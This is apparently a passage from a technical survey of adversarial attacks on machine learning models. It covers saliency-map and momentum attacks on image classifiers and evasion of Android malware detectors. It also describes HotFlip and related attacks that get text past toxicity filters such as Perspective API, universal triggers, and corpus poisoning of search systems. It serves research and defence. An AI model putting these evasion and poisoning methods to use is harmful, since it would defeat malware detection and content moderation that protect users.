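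Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, corrected this by multiplying each other class's derivative by that class's current probability. They justified the weights with the derivative of the log-probability of the target, where Z stands for the logits and F for the probabilities:

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

This is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the target class, with the sign reversed. The correction therefore restores part of what JSMA omits by using raw logits instead of the loss. A second variant, Taylor JSMA, also favours pixels that can be brightened more.

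On a LeNet with 99.49% test accuracy, the original JSMA succeeded 87.3% of the time, the weighted version 97.0% and Taylor JSMA 98.7%. On a slightly less accurate LeNet, the original reached 96.7%, close to the 97% that Papernot and colleagues had published, so their result depends partly on the network they attacked. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack still changed fewer values than either variant, but it took about an hour and a half to make nine adversarial versions of one image, while the variants took 100 seconds.

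*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) removed the need to choose a target class. At every step, the attack considers all classes and both brightening and darkening, and changes the pair of pixels with the highest score. On MNIST, it changed an average of 14.9 pixels. Wiyatno and Xu also tried several versions of JSMA on networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that pushes the network's probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that their derivatives almost vanish. Versions that used probabilities fooled these networks on only 0.1% of digits, while versions that used logits succeeded on at least 98.7%. This contradicts Carlini and Wagner, who had found that both kinds failed. The probability versions failed for the same reason as the attack without mimicry on the neural network in the PDF experiment.

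Newer attacks handle the L0 norm differently. A count of altered pixels changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to pixel i and σ is a small positive number. An unaltered pixel adds 0, and a pixel with a large change adds almost 1. If σ is 0.001, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attacker can then use ordinary gradient descent to reduce the number of altered pixels.

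Sparse-PGD adapts PGD to a fixed number of pixels. According to *SegPAR* (2026), it stores the size of the changes separately from a mask of which pixels to change, and updates both. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) ranks it as the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget, but notes that it uses gradients to predict the effect of full pixel changes, and these predictions can be wrong. That paper's own attack uses the gradient to suggest changes and keeps them only if the actual loss does not get worse, much as the PDF attack did.

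### Android apps and binary features

The L0 norm is one of several reasonable ways to measure a change to an image, but it is the natural choice for binary features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, so every change has a size of exactly 1. The L1 norm therefore equals the L0 norm, the L2 norm is the square root of the L0 norm, and the L-infinity norm is 1 however many features the attacker changes. FGSM's small shifts are impossible here, as they were for PDF keywords. Links in a graph are also either present or absent, and researchers later adapted saliency maps to them.

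Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial examples for malware detection*, applied JSMA to Android malware. They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. It describes each app with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. A malicious app has 62 of these features on average. Grosse and colleagues trained their own neural network on this data, with two hidden layers of 200 units, and attacked it under three constraints:

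- The attacker may only add features, as in the PDF attack.
- The attacker may only add features that appear in the manifest, a file in which the app declares its components and permissions. Each addition takes one line and leaves the program code alone.
- The attacker may add at most 20 features.

At each step, the attack computes the derivative of the "benign" probability with respect to every permitted feature that the app lacks, then adds the feature with the largest derivative. It stops when the app is classified as benign, when it has used up the budget, or when no remaining feature has a positive derivative.

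The attack doesn't need to search pairs of features. With two classes and probabilities as outputs, any change that raises the probability of "benign" lowers that of "malicious" by the same amount, so JSMA's second condition never rules anything out. Avoiding pairs matters in practice because the roughly 234,000 manifest features form about 27 billion of them. Grosse and colleagues derived their method from JSMA, but it closely resembles the step that Biggio and colleagues used for PDFs.

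The attack made the network miss 63% to 69% of the malware it had previously detected, depending on the share of malware in the training batches. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), tested 14 network shapes and found success rates from 35% to 84%, with no clear link between shape and vulnerability. Against the main network, the attack needed about 14 additions on average. The success rates are lower than the 97% on digits, but the Android attacker had far less freedom. Grosse and colleagues did not report running the altered apps, and relied on the constraints to keep the apps working.

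Across all the malware, the attack used only 89 different features. Against two of the three versions of the main network, it added the permission to modify audio settings to more than 80% of the samples. Although the network is nonlinear, the same few features helped the attack on almost every sample, much like the good words that spammers add to their messages.

Grosse and colleagues also tried to make the detector more robust. Giving it fewer features usually made the attack easier, because each remaining feature had more influence. When they trained the network only on manifest features, the attack's success rate rose to as much as 99%. Defensive distillation reduced the success rate to around 40%, but it also made the detector miss more unaltered malware. Retraining one network on 100 adversarial apps lowered the rate from 73% to 67%, while using 250 raised it to 79%. None of these tests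 involved an adaptive attack.

Attackers who can also edit an app's code have more options. *Android HIV* (2018) reports an attack on the original Drebin detector, which shares its name with the dataset. Inserting a little code into malicious apps reduced the detection rate from 97% to 0%.

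## Momentum and attacks that carry over to unseen models

FGSM, PGD and JSMA need derivatives that only someone with the model's weights can compute. The attackers in the PDF experiment avoided this requirement by training a surrogate on their own files. That is harder when the target was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples that an outsider can't collect. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) solved this problem by using the target to label the surrogate's training data.

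### Learning from the target's answers

Their attacker can send any input to the target but sees only the class it returns, without probabilities. The attacker trains the surrogate, which the paper calls a substitute, in rounds:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Query the target for their labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
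4. Make one new input from each input in the collection, add them to it, and go back to step 2.

The new inputs come from this formula:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

Here c is the class the target assigned to x, F_c is the substitute's output for that class, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The derivatives are the part of JSMA's forward derivative for class c. Each step moves x in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, where extra labels help most to locate the target's class boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

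The attacker's collection of inputs doubles every round, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a way to slow this growth. After σ normal rounds, the attacker creates new inputs from only a random sample of κ existing ones per round. This reduces the number of queries over ρ rounds from n · 2^ρ to n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ), where n is the size of the initial collection. For example, if the attacker starts with 100 inputs, doubles them three times and then adds 400 in each of three more rounds, the total is 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

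For the main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy without revealing its design. A substitute whose training set started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad classified only 67.00% of MNIST test images correctly, but FGSM images made on it with ε = 0.3, a visible change, fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72% of the time. Starting with 150 real MNIST images instead raised this to 84.24%. Images made on logistic regression substitutes, which are linear, fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

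The substitute can be inaccurate as long as its gradients point in roughly the same directions as the target's. Papernot and colleagues found that the two models' gradients were correlated. They also concluded that the substitute's architecture matters little, but attacks using the nine architectures they tested had success rates from 43% to 76% at ε = 0.4, and the target's own architecture did best. Because the attacker computes gradients on the substitute, a defence that only flattens the target's gradients doesn't stop the attack.

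### Underfitting and overfitting the source model

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wanted an attack that needs no queries to the target model. They objected that training a substitute model takes too many queries on a dataset as large as ImageNet. They also wrote, incorrectly, that this training requires the target's full probabilities, when its labels are enough.

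An attacker who can't query the target model has to make the images on another model, the source. Dong and colleagues saw drawbacks in both FGSM and iterated FGSM, which they compared to underfitting and overfitting in training. FGSM assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line. This assumption fails at large ε, and the attack often misses even on the source model. Iterated FGSM almost always fools the source, but it may be climbing a peak in the loss that other models don't have.

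### The momentum method

Their solution borrows momentum from the training of neural networks, where each update also depends on earlier gradients. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) starts from the original image, x₀ = x, with an empty memory, g₀ = 0. It then repeats two lines T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line updates the memory. It divides the gradient at the current image by its L1 norm, so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. Without this division, an iteration with an unusually large gradient would dominate the memory. The line then multiplies the old memory by the decay factor μ and adds the normalised gradient. With μ = 0 the attack is iterated FGSM, and with μ = 1 the memory is the plain sum of the normalised gradients so far.

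The second line moves each pixel up or down by α, depending on the sign of the accumulated gradient. Because α = ε/T, the T steps together can't move a pixel by more than ε. Researchers later also used accumulated gradients to choose which edges of a graph to change.

Suppose an image has two pixels, T is 2 and μ is 1. The first normalised gradient is (0.6, 0.4), so both methods brighten both pixels by ε/2. Their images are still identical, so they also compute the same second gradient, (0.7, −0.3). The plain method follows the signs of this gradient. It brightens the first pixel again and darkens the second back to its original value. MI-FGSM adds the two gradients and gets (1.3, 0.1). Both entries are positive, so it brightens both pixels again. The total change is (ε, 0) for the plain method and (ε, ε) for MI-FGSM. If μ were 0.5, the second entry would be 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1, and MI-FGSM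 would also darken the second pixel.

### Results on ImageNet

Dong and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly. They set ε to 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, used ten iterations, and set μ to 1, which worked best in their tests. Some of the targets had undergone ensemble adversarial training, a defence that trains a network on adversarial images made against other networks as well as itself. These are the success rates of images made on Inception v3, in per cent:

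| Target | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the source) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (two versions) | 10.9–11.3 | 6.4–7.5 | 15.1–15.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

Momentum roughly doubled the iterated attack's transfer rate without lowering its success rate on the source model. Iterating did not always reduce transfer, since images made on Inception v4 or Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v3 slightly more often with iterated FGSM than with a single step. All three methods mostly failed on the adversarially trained networks.

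### Attacking several models at once

An image that fools several models is more likely to exploit something they have in common, and so to fool another one. The attacker can combine the models by averaging their losses or their probabilities, but Dong and colleagues found that it works better to average their logits:

l(x) = Σₖ wₖ lₖ(x)

Here lₖ(x) is the list of logits from model k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The attack converts the averaged logits into probabilities, computes one cross-entropy loss and follows its gradient.

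Dong and colleagues suggest that averaging logits works better because logits retain more detail. The formula for cross-entropy gives a more concrete reason. With two classes, if the attacker averages the losses, each model's contribution to the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class. This factor is 0.99 for a model that the attack has already fooled (p = 0.01) but 0.001 for one that is still right (p = 0.999), so the next step mostly follows the model that is already wrong. If the attacker averages the logits first, all the models share one factor.

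To test this, Dong and colleagues attacked three of the four ordinary networks together and tried the images on the fourth:

| Held-out target | Iterated FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, losses | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.1 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| Inception v4 | 61.0 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.4 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |

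Using several models helped about as much as momentum did. Iterated FGSM on three networks transferred better than MI-FGSM had from Inception v3 alone.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" tested MI-FGSM on each adversarially trained network using images made by attacking the six other networks together for 20 iterations. These images fooled the two adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 37.6% and 40.3% of the time, and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 23.3% of the time. Iterated FGSM succeeded about half as often. Each set of six included two networks with the same defence as the target, so an attacker without such networks would probably do worse.

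This combination won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, as the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), confirms. The organisers ran every entry on 5,000 images with budgets from 4 to 16 and scored the results against all the defences other teams had submitted. For the untargeted contest, Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and used ten iterations.

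### Why momentum helps

Dong and colleagues believed that momentum carries the attack past poor local maxima. In their account, different models have similar class boundaries, but each also has its own small pockets of error. Iterated FGSM gets caught in these pockets, while a steadier direction passes through them. They measured the angle between successive steps and found that MI-FGSM changed direction less. This is consistent with their account but doesn't show that the attack escaped poor local maxima. They also mentioned another possible explanation, that steadier steps add up to a larger change in the L2 norm.

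In the two-pixel example, both methods stay within the same L-infinity budget, but MI-FGSM's change is √2 times as large in the L2 norm. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, found the same effect in real images. They measured the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm adjusted for image size. With a budget of 16, PGD changed images by about 7 and its momentum version by about 12.

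They then ran seven optimisation methods on four source networks and tested the resulting images on nine others. When they stopped every attack at the same loss on the source, the methods that made larger changes generally transferred better. Momentum made smaller changes than plain gradient descent and transferred less well. When they instead stopped every attack at a change of 15, almost all the methods transferred equally well. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks in real computer-vision settings, also found that transfer depends closely on the L2 norm and not on the L-infinity norm.

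FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε yet transferred less well than MI-FGSM, so the size of the change can't be the only reason MI-FGSM transfers well. Dong and colleagues also ran an experiment that capped the L2 norm of the change. The one-step attack used the whole budget and fooled a held-out Inception v3 52.7% of the time. The momentum attack's ten steps could not add up to a larger change, yet it succeeded 89.7% of the time, so it must have found a better direction. Its lead over the plain iterated attack, which succeeded 65.3% of the time, is harder to interpret, because steps that keep changing direction add up to a smaller change.

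In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) studied how transfer relates to the way altered pixels work together. If changing one pixel helps the attack by 1, changing another helps by 1, and changing both helps by 5, the pair has an interaction of 3. The full definition averages this difference over the possible sets of other altered pixels. A perturbation with strong interactions depends on combinations of changes that affect the source model but may not affect another model. Wang, Ren and colleagues stopped all their attacks at the same L2 size and found that perturbations with stronger interactions transferred less well. Penalising interactions during the attack improved transfer.

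*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2021) proved that iterated attacks produce stronger interactions between pixel perturbations than one-step attacks, and that momentum reduces these interactions. The proof for momentum concerns a modified method that averages the gradients, because the original can't be compared with the plain attack at equal perturbation size. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extended the argument to eleven other methods, but it leaves out the sign and clip operations. In MI-FGSM the sign operation determines how far each pixel moves, so the proofs apply to a simpler attack than the one that won the NIPS 2017 competition.

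In *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), Tao, Dai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the sign operation. Iterated FGSM and MI-FGSM move every pixel by α even when its derivative is almost zero, so they can't settle on a maximum and may jump back and forth across it. Tao, Dai and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on Inception v3. Iterated FGSM succeeded 37.1% of the time after two steps but 15.5% after twenty. MI-FGSM also succeeded less often with more iterations, whereas Dong and colleagues, who had stopped at ten, found that its success rate held up.

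Tao, Dai and colleagues multiply each pixel's accumulated gradient by a factor that can only shrink from one step to the next. This raised MI-FGSM's success on Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%, but on ViT, a vision transformer, only from 12.5% to 13.4%. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), Tao, Long and colleagues use a related method that divides the accumulated gradient by a running average of its past size. Both groups prove that their methods converge if the loss has a simple enough shape, but these proofs concern only the source model. An attack that increases the source model's loss more efficiently could also overfit to that model more. Tao, Dai and colleagues also tuned the step size to balance transfer against visibility, so part of their gain may come from larger changes to the image.

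### Transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions. For most of them, they made the images on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and, for untargeted attacks, ten iterations. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure |
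|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 15.8 |
| Iterated FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 88.9 |

VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and DiffPure is a defence that cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. Momentum still beats plain iteration in every case, but its lead over FGSM is much smaller than in the 2017 results, and it does worse than FGSM against DiffPure. The first three attacks have nearly the same success on the adversarially trained network. This may be because the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including any the network would have given without an attack.

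MEF looks for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high even at the worst point nearby. An image at such a maximum is more likely to remain adversarial when another model's decision boundary lies in a slightly different place. OPS collects gradients over many randomly transformed and slightly perturbed versions of the image, which makes one source network behave somewhat like many. It fooled ViT far more often than a basic ensemble attack built on four convolutional networks, which succeeded 32.2% of the time. Although the benchmark limits only the L-infinity norm, larger changes can't explain these results, because FGSM already changes every pixel by nearly the maximum allowed.

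Some newer attacks do worse than older ones. On Inception v3, the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM reached 33.0% and 39.7%, while the earlier VMI-FGSM reached 57.3%. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute such cases to papers that compared their attacks with weak ones. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image-recognition service, and also found problems in earlier evaluations.

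Averaging logits was still effective in 2023, when *BlackboxBench* tested 98 pairs of transfer attacks. The best pair had a success rate of 78.5% and combined Dong and colleagues' logit ensemble with SIA, which splits the image into blocks and transforms each block differently.

Targeted attacks transfer less reliably than untargeted ones, because the other model has to output the specific class the attacker chose. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues gave these attacks 300 iterations. L2T, which learns which transformations to apply at each step, made Inception v3 output the chosen class 79.4% of the time and ViT 41.5%, but the adversarially trained network only 0.2%. OPS succeeded more often on defended networks (36% to 70%) than on undefended ones other than the source (13% to 34%).

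Transfer attacks now also work on models that match pictures with captions. Tao, Dai and colleagues made adversarial inputs on one such model, ALBEF, using half the perturbation budget of the ImageNet tests, and tried them on a version of another, CLIP. When CLIP had to find the caption for a picture, plain PGD succeeded 9% of the time. SA-AET, an attack designed for these models, succeeded 54% of the time, and shrinking its steps raised this to 60%.

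## Using gradients to swap letters and words

A letter, like a keyword in a PDF, can't change by a fraction, so most early attacks on text used rules of thumb or random typos instead of gradients. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to rank every possible letter swap with a single gradient. Daniel Lowd, a co-author, had earlier studied spam filters with Meek, and the paper traces its history to that work. It doesn't cite the gradient attack on PDF malware, although that attack chose keywords in much the same way.

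### A swap as a vector

The classifier in the paper reads text one character at a time and represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the character. In a three-letter alphabet, "a" would be (1, 0, 0) and "b" would be (0, 1, 0). An FGSM step of size 0.1 might turn "a" into (0.9, 0.1, −0.1), which doesn't stand for any letter. The nearest valid vector is still "a", so rounding undoes the attack.

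Ebrahimi and colleagues instead write the whole swap as a vector v, with −1 at the old letter, +1 at the new one and 0 everywhere else. To replace "a" with "b", v is (−1, 1, 0), because adding this to (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 0). The gradient then predicts how much the swap will change the loss:

L(x + v, y) − L(x, y) ≈ ∇ₓL(x, y) · v

The product on the right multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. Only two entries of v are not zero, so only two derivatives remain:

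estimated gain = ∂L/∂x_new − ∂L/∂x_old

The model's first layer looks up a short list of numbers for each symbol, called its embedding. At each position, the loss has a derivative for every letter, including letters that don't appear in the text. The derivative for "b" measures how the loss would change if a little of the embedding of "b" were mixed in at that position.

Suppose the derivative is 0.2 for the current letter, 1.1 for one candidate and 0.5 for another. The first swap has an estimated gain of 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 and the second a gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the attack ranks the first higher. At another position in the text, the current letter may have a derivative of 0.8 and a candidate 1.4. That swap has an estimated gain of only 0.6, even though its new letter has the largest derivative.

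A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character swaps. To measure their effects exactly, an attacker would have to run the classifier once for each swap. HotFlip runs it once forward to get the loss and once backward to get all the derivatives, then estimates each swap's effect by subtracting the old character's derivative from the new one's.

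One swap is sometimes enough to change a classifier's prediction. In a news story about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

### Insertions, deletions and several changes

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps. The classifier pads every word with blanks to a fixed length, so turning "you" into "yoTu" takes two swaps, one changing "u" to "T" and the other changing the blank after it to "u". Deleting the first letter of "lowered" takes seven, because every later letter moves one place to the left and a blank fills the last place.

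The attack adds up the estimated gains of these swaps and divides the total by √(2N), the length of a vector that contains N swaps. The divisor is about 1.4 for one swap and 3.7 for the deletion in "lowered". Without this division, edits made of many swaps could outrank single swaps just because they change more entries.

To make several edits, the attacker could simply apply the best one, recompute the gradient and repeat. However, the edit that looks best alone may not belong to the best combination. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several altered versions of the text at once:

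1. Compute the gradient for each version in the beam.
2. Estimate the gain of every possible edit to each version.
3. Add each estimate to the gains of the edits that version already contains.
4. Keep the versions with the highest totals and repeat.

For a beam of 10 versions and a budget of 20 edits, this takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Measuring every swap exactly would take almost 2.8 million forward passes.

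### When the estimate is wrong

The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the old letter and the new one. If the loss levels off or reverses along the way, the estimate is too high and can even have the wrong sign. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that this kind of approximation is most accurate close to the starting point, so it is less reliable when the new symbol's embedding is very different from the old one's. Edits chosen from the same gradient can also interact in ways that their separate estimates don't account for.

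In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) swapped one character in every word of their German test sentences and compared the predicted and actual increases in the translation model's loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order. The predictions also varied less than the actual increases. This was a demanding test, because the prediction for each sentence ignored all interactions between its swaps.

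The gradient estimate is less reliable for choosing the best replacement from a large vocabulary. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) tested it on models that read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The replacement ranked first by the estimate was the best one only 9% of the time, though it was among the ten best 58% of the time.

Many later attacks therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist, then run the model on every candidate in it. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) built one such version of HotFlip in *White-to-Black*. It needed an average of 3.2 swaps to get a toxic comment past a classifier, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 10, but each swap took about four times as long to find.

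### Results on news stories

The main test used AG's News, a collection of short news stories in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the classifier on 120,000 stories and kept 7,600 for testing. The attack could change at most 10% of a story's characters. It also could not turn a word into another word in the model's vocabulary, since that is more likely to change the meaning.

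In a first experiment on a tenth of the test stories, the attack fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong answer. When the threshold was 50%, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character story. Around 80% of the edits were swaps, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

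A second experiment used the full test set, allowed only swaps and counted any wrong answer as a success. It compared an ordinary classifier with three that had also trained on altered stories:

| Alterations used in training | Error on unaltered stories | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Small changes to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
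| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Embeddings allow small steps, but the results don't correspond to any text anyone could type. Training on real swaps protected the classifier better and made it slightly more accurate on unaltered stories. Still, the attack succeeded against it more than two thirds of the time. Beam search was too slow to use during training, so the training attack computed one gradient and made all its swaps at once. The test attack used beam search and was stronger, much as PGD is stronger than the single-step attack used in FGSM training.

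Ebrahimi and colleagues also had at least three Mechanical Turk workers label each of 600 stories. The classifier had originally labelled all 600 correctly, but it mislabelled the 300 that the attack altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the edits rarely change the meaning of a sentence. Like the JSMA study with digits, the experiment tested only whether people could still classify the stories, not whether they noticed the changes.

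### Why few word swaps survived

The same formula works for a model that reads whole words, with one-hot vectors that cover a vocabulary instead of an alphabet. The difficulty is keeping the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the classifier's answer, but it changes the correct answer too. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only under these conditions:

- The two words' embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
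- Both words are the same part of speech.
- The old word is not a very common one such as "the", and the new word is not just another form of it.

One or two such swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences from film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one of them, a hostile reviewer had called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and the attack replaced "good" with "terrific".

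The conditions leave few candidate words, and swapping them in probably has little effect because the classifier treats words with similar embeddings similarly. Typos give the attacker more options. A character-level model computes an embedding from any spelling, and changing one letter can change that embedding a lot. When "local" became "loral", the closest words in the model's representation were "moral" and "coral". A word-level model, by contrast, treats every unfamiliar spelling as the same unknown word.

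Attacks with looser conditions succeed more often, but many of their results aren't valid adversarial examples. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a gradient-based word attack whose developers found that 56.5% of its results changed the meaning of the text.

### Choosing a particular mistranslation

In 2017 Facebook's translation system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and the mistake led to a wrongful arrest. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou cite this case to show that some translation errors matter far more than others. They extended HotFlip to remove a chosen word from a translation or replace it with another, which only required changing the loss function. They also added an edit that swaps two neighbouring characters.

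Gradients helped only modestly when the attack could cause any error. With one swap in every word, random swaps reduced the French system's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from about 37 to 6.98, and gradient-chosen swaps reduced it to 4.27. For some other kinds of edit, random choices worked as well. Gradients helped much more when the attack had to remove a particular word from the translation. On French sentences, successful attacks needed 1.9 edits on average with gradients and 7.7 without. In a German example, a misspelling of "Psychotherapeut" made the system output "psychopath" instead of "therapist".

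### Training a network to imitate the attack

HotFlip has to run a new search for every text and needs the classifier's weights. Gil and colleagues avoided both problems by training a second network, DistFlip, to imitate HotFlip. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, using their own toxicity classifier as the surrogate, and recorded every swap. From these records, DistFlip learned to predict which character HotFlip would change in a comment and which character would replace it.

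The best version of DistFlip needed 5.05 swaps per comment, compared with 56 for random swaps and 4.5 or 4.6 for HotFlip with beam search. It was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with beam search. DistFlip needs no gradients after training, so an attacker can also use it against an unknown classifier.

Gil and colleagues tried this on Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. They altered 136 toxic comments, making an average of five swaps in each. The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic", including those that the service moved only to "uncertain". In a separate check, people judged 87.6% of altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

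Google will close Perspective API at the end of 2026, according to the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Newer filters have not solved the problem. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's latest moderation model withstands adversarially altered hate speech only slightly better than its predecessor.

### Triggers that work on any input

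In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found short phrases, called triggers, that mislead a neural network when added to many different texts, much as spammers add good words to get past a filter. They placed a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts, averaged the gradient over the batch and used HotFlip's estimate to choose better words, repeating this until the trigger stopped improving. They also tried moving the embeddings in small steps and rounding each to the nearest real word, but this took longer to find good triggers.

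Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Simple checks can detect this nonsense phrase, according to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later paper that looks for natural-sounding triggers.

The most effective trigger was the word "nobody". In the SNLI dataset, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, three models were right about 90% of the time. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced their accuracy on these pairs to 0.5% or less, even for one model that Wallace and colleagues had not used to find the trigger.

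"Nobody" works because it is strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. Wallace and colleagues found they could pick such words by counting, without gradients. Adding "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%. The models had learned a shortcut from the dataset, which also helps explain why the trigger transferred. However, "nobody" can change what a sentence means, and the experiment still counted the original label as correct, so some of these errors may be reasonable answers.

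### Search engines and prompts

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) lists further uses of HotFlip in translation, data augmentation and explaining models' decisions. The paper itself studies attacks on search systems that compare embeddings of questions and passages. An attacker adds passages written to appear in the results for many different questions. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, although it changes the searched collection, not the model's training data.

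Li and colleagues cut the time to write one such passage from four hours to 15 minutes by replacing each batch of questions with its average embedding. When they added ten passages to a collection of 2.7 million from Wikipedia, at least one appeared in the top 20 results for 96.9% of new questions on one search model, but for only 2.9% on another. Passages written for one model seldom worked on a different one. Su and colleagues note that other researchers have adapted HotFlip's estimate to search for adversarial prompts for large language models.

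### Typos and newer models

HotFlip's letter gradients exist only for models that take individual characters as input. Most current language models take tokens instead, so a typo can replace one token with several others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore went back to querying the model. Their attack, Charmer, first measures how much each position in the text matters by inserting a space there. It then tries every character at the 20 most important positions and keeps the edit that raises the loss most. On AG's News, it fooled BERT, a widely used language model, 98.51% of the time with an average of 3.68 edits.

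Spelling defences had seemed to stop such attacks. Charmer succeeded only 0.96% of the time against one defence, which gives similarly spelled words the same code, when the attack followed the rules of earlier tests. These rules included bans on changing a word's first or last letter and on using anything except lowercase English letters. Dropping only the lowercase rule raised the success rate to 98.09%.

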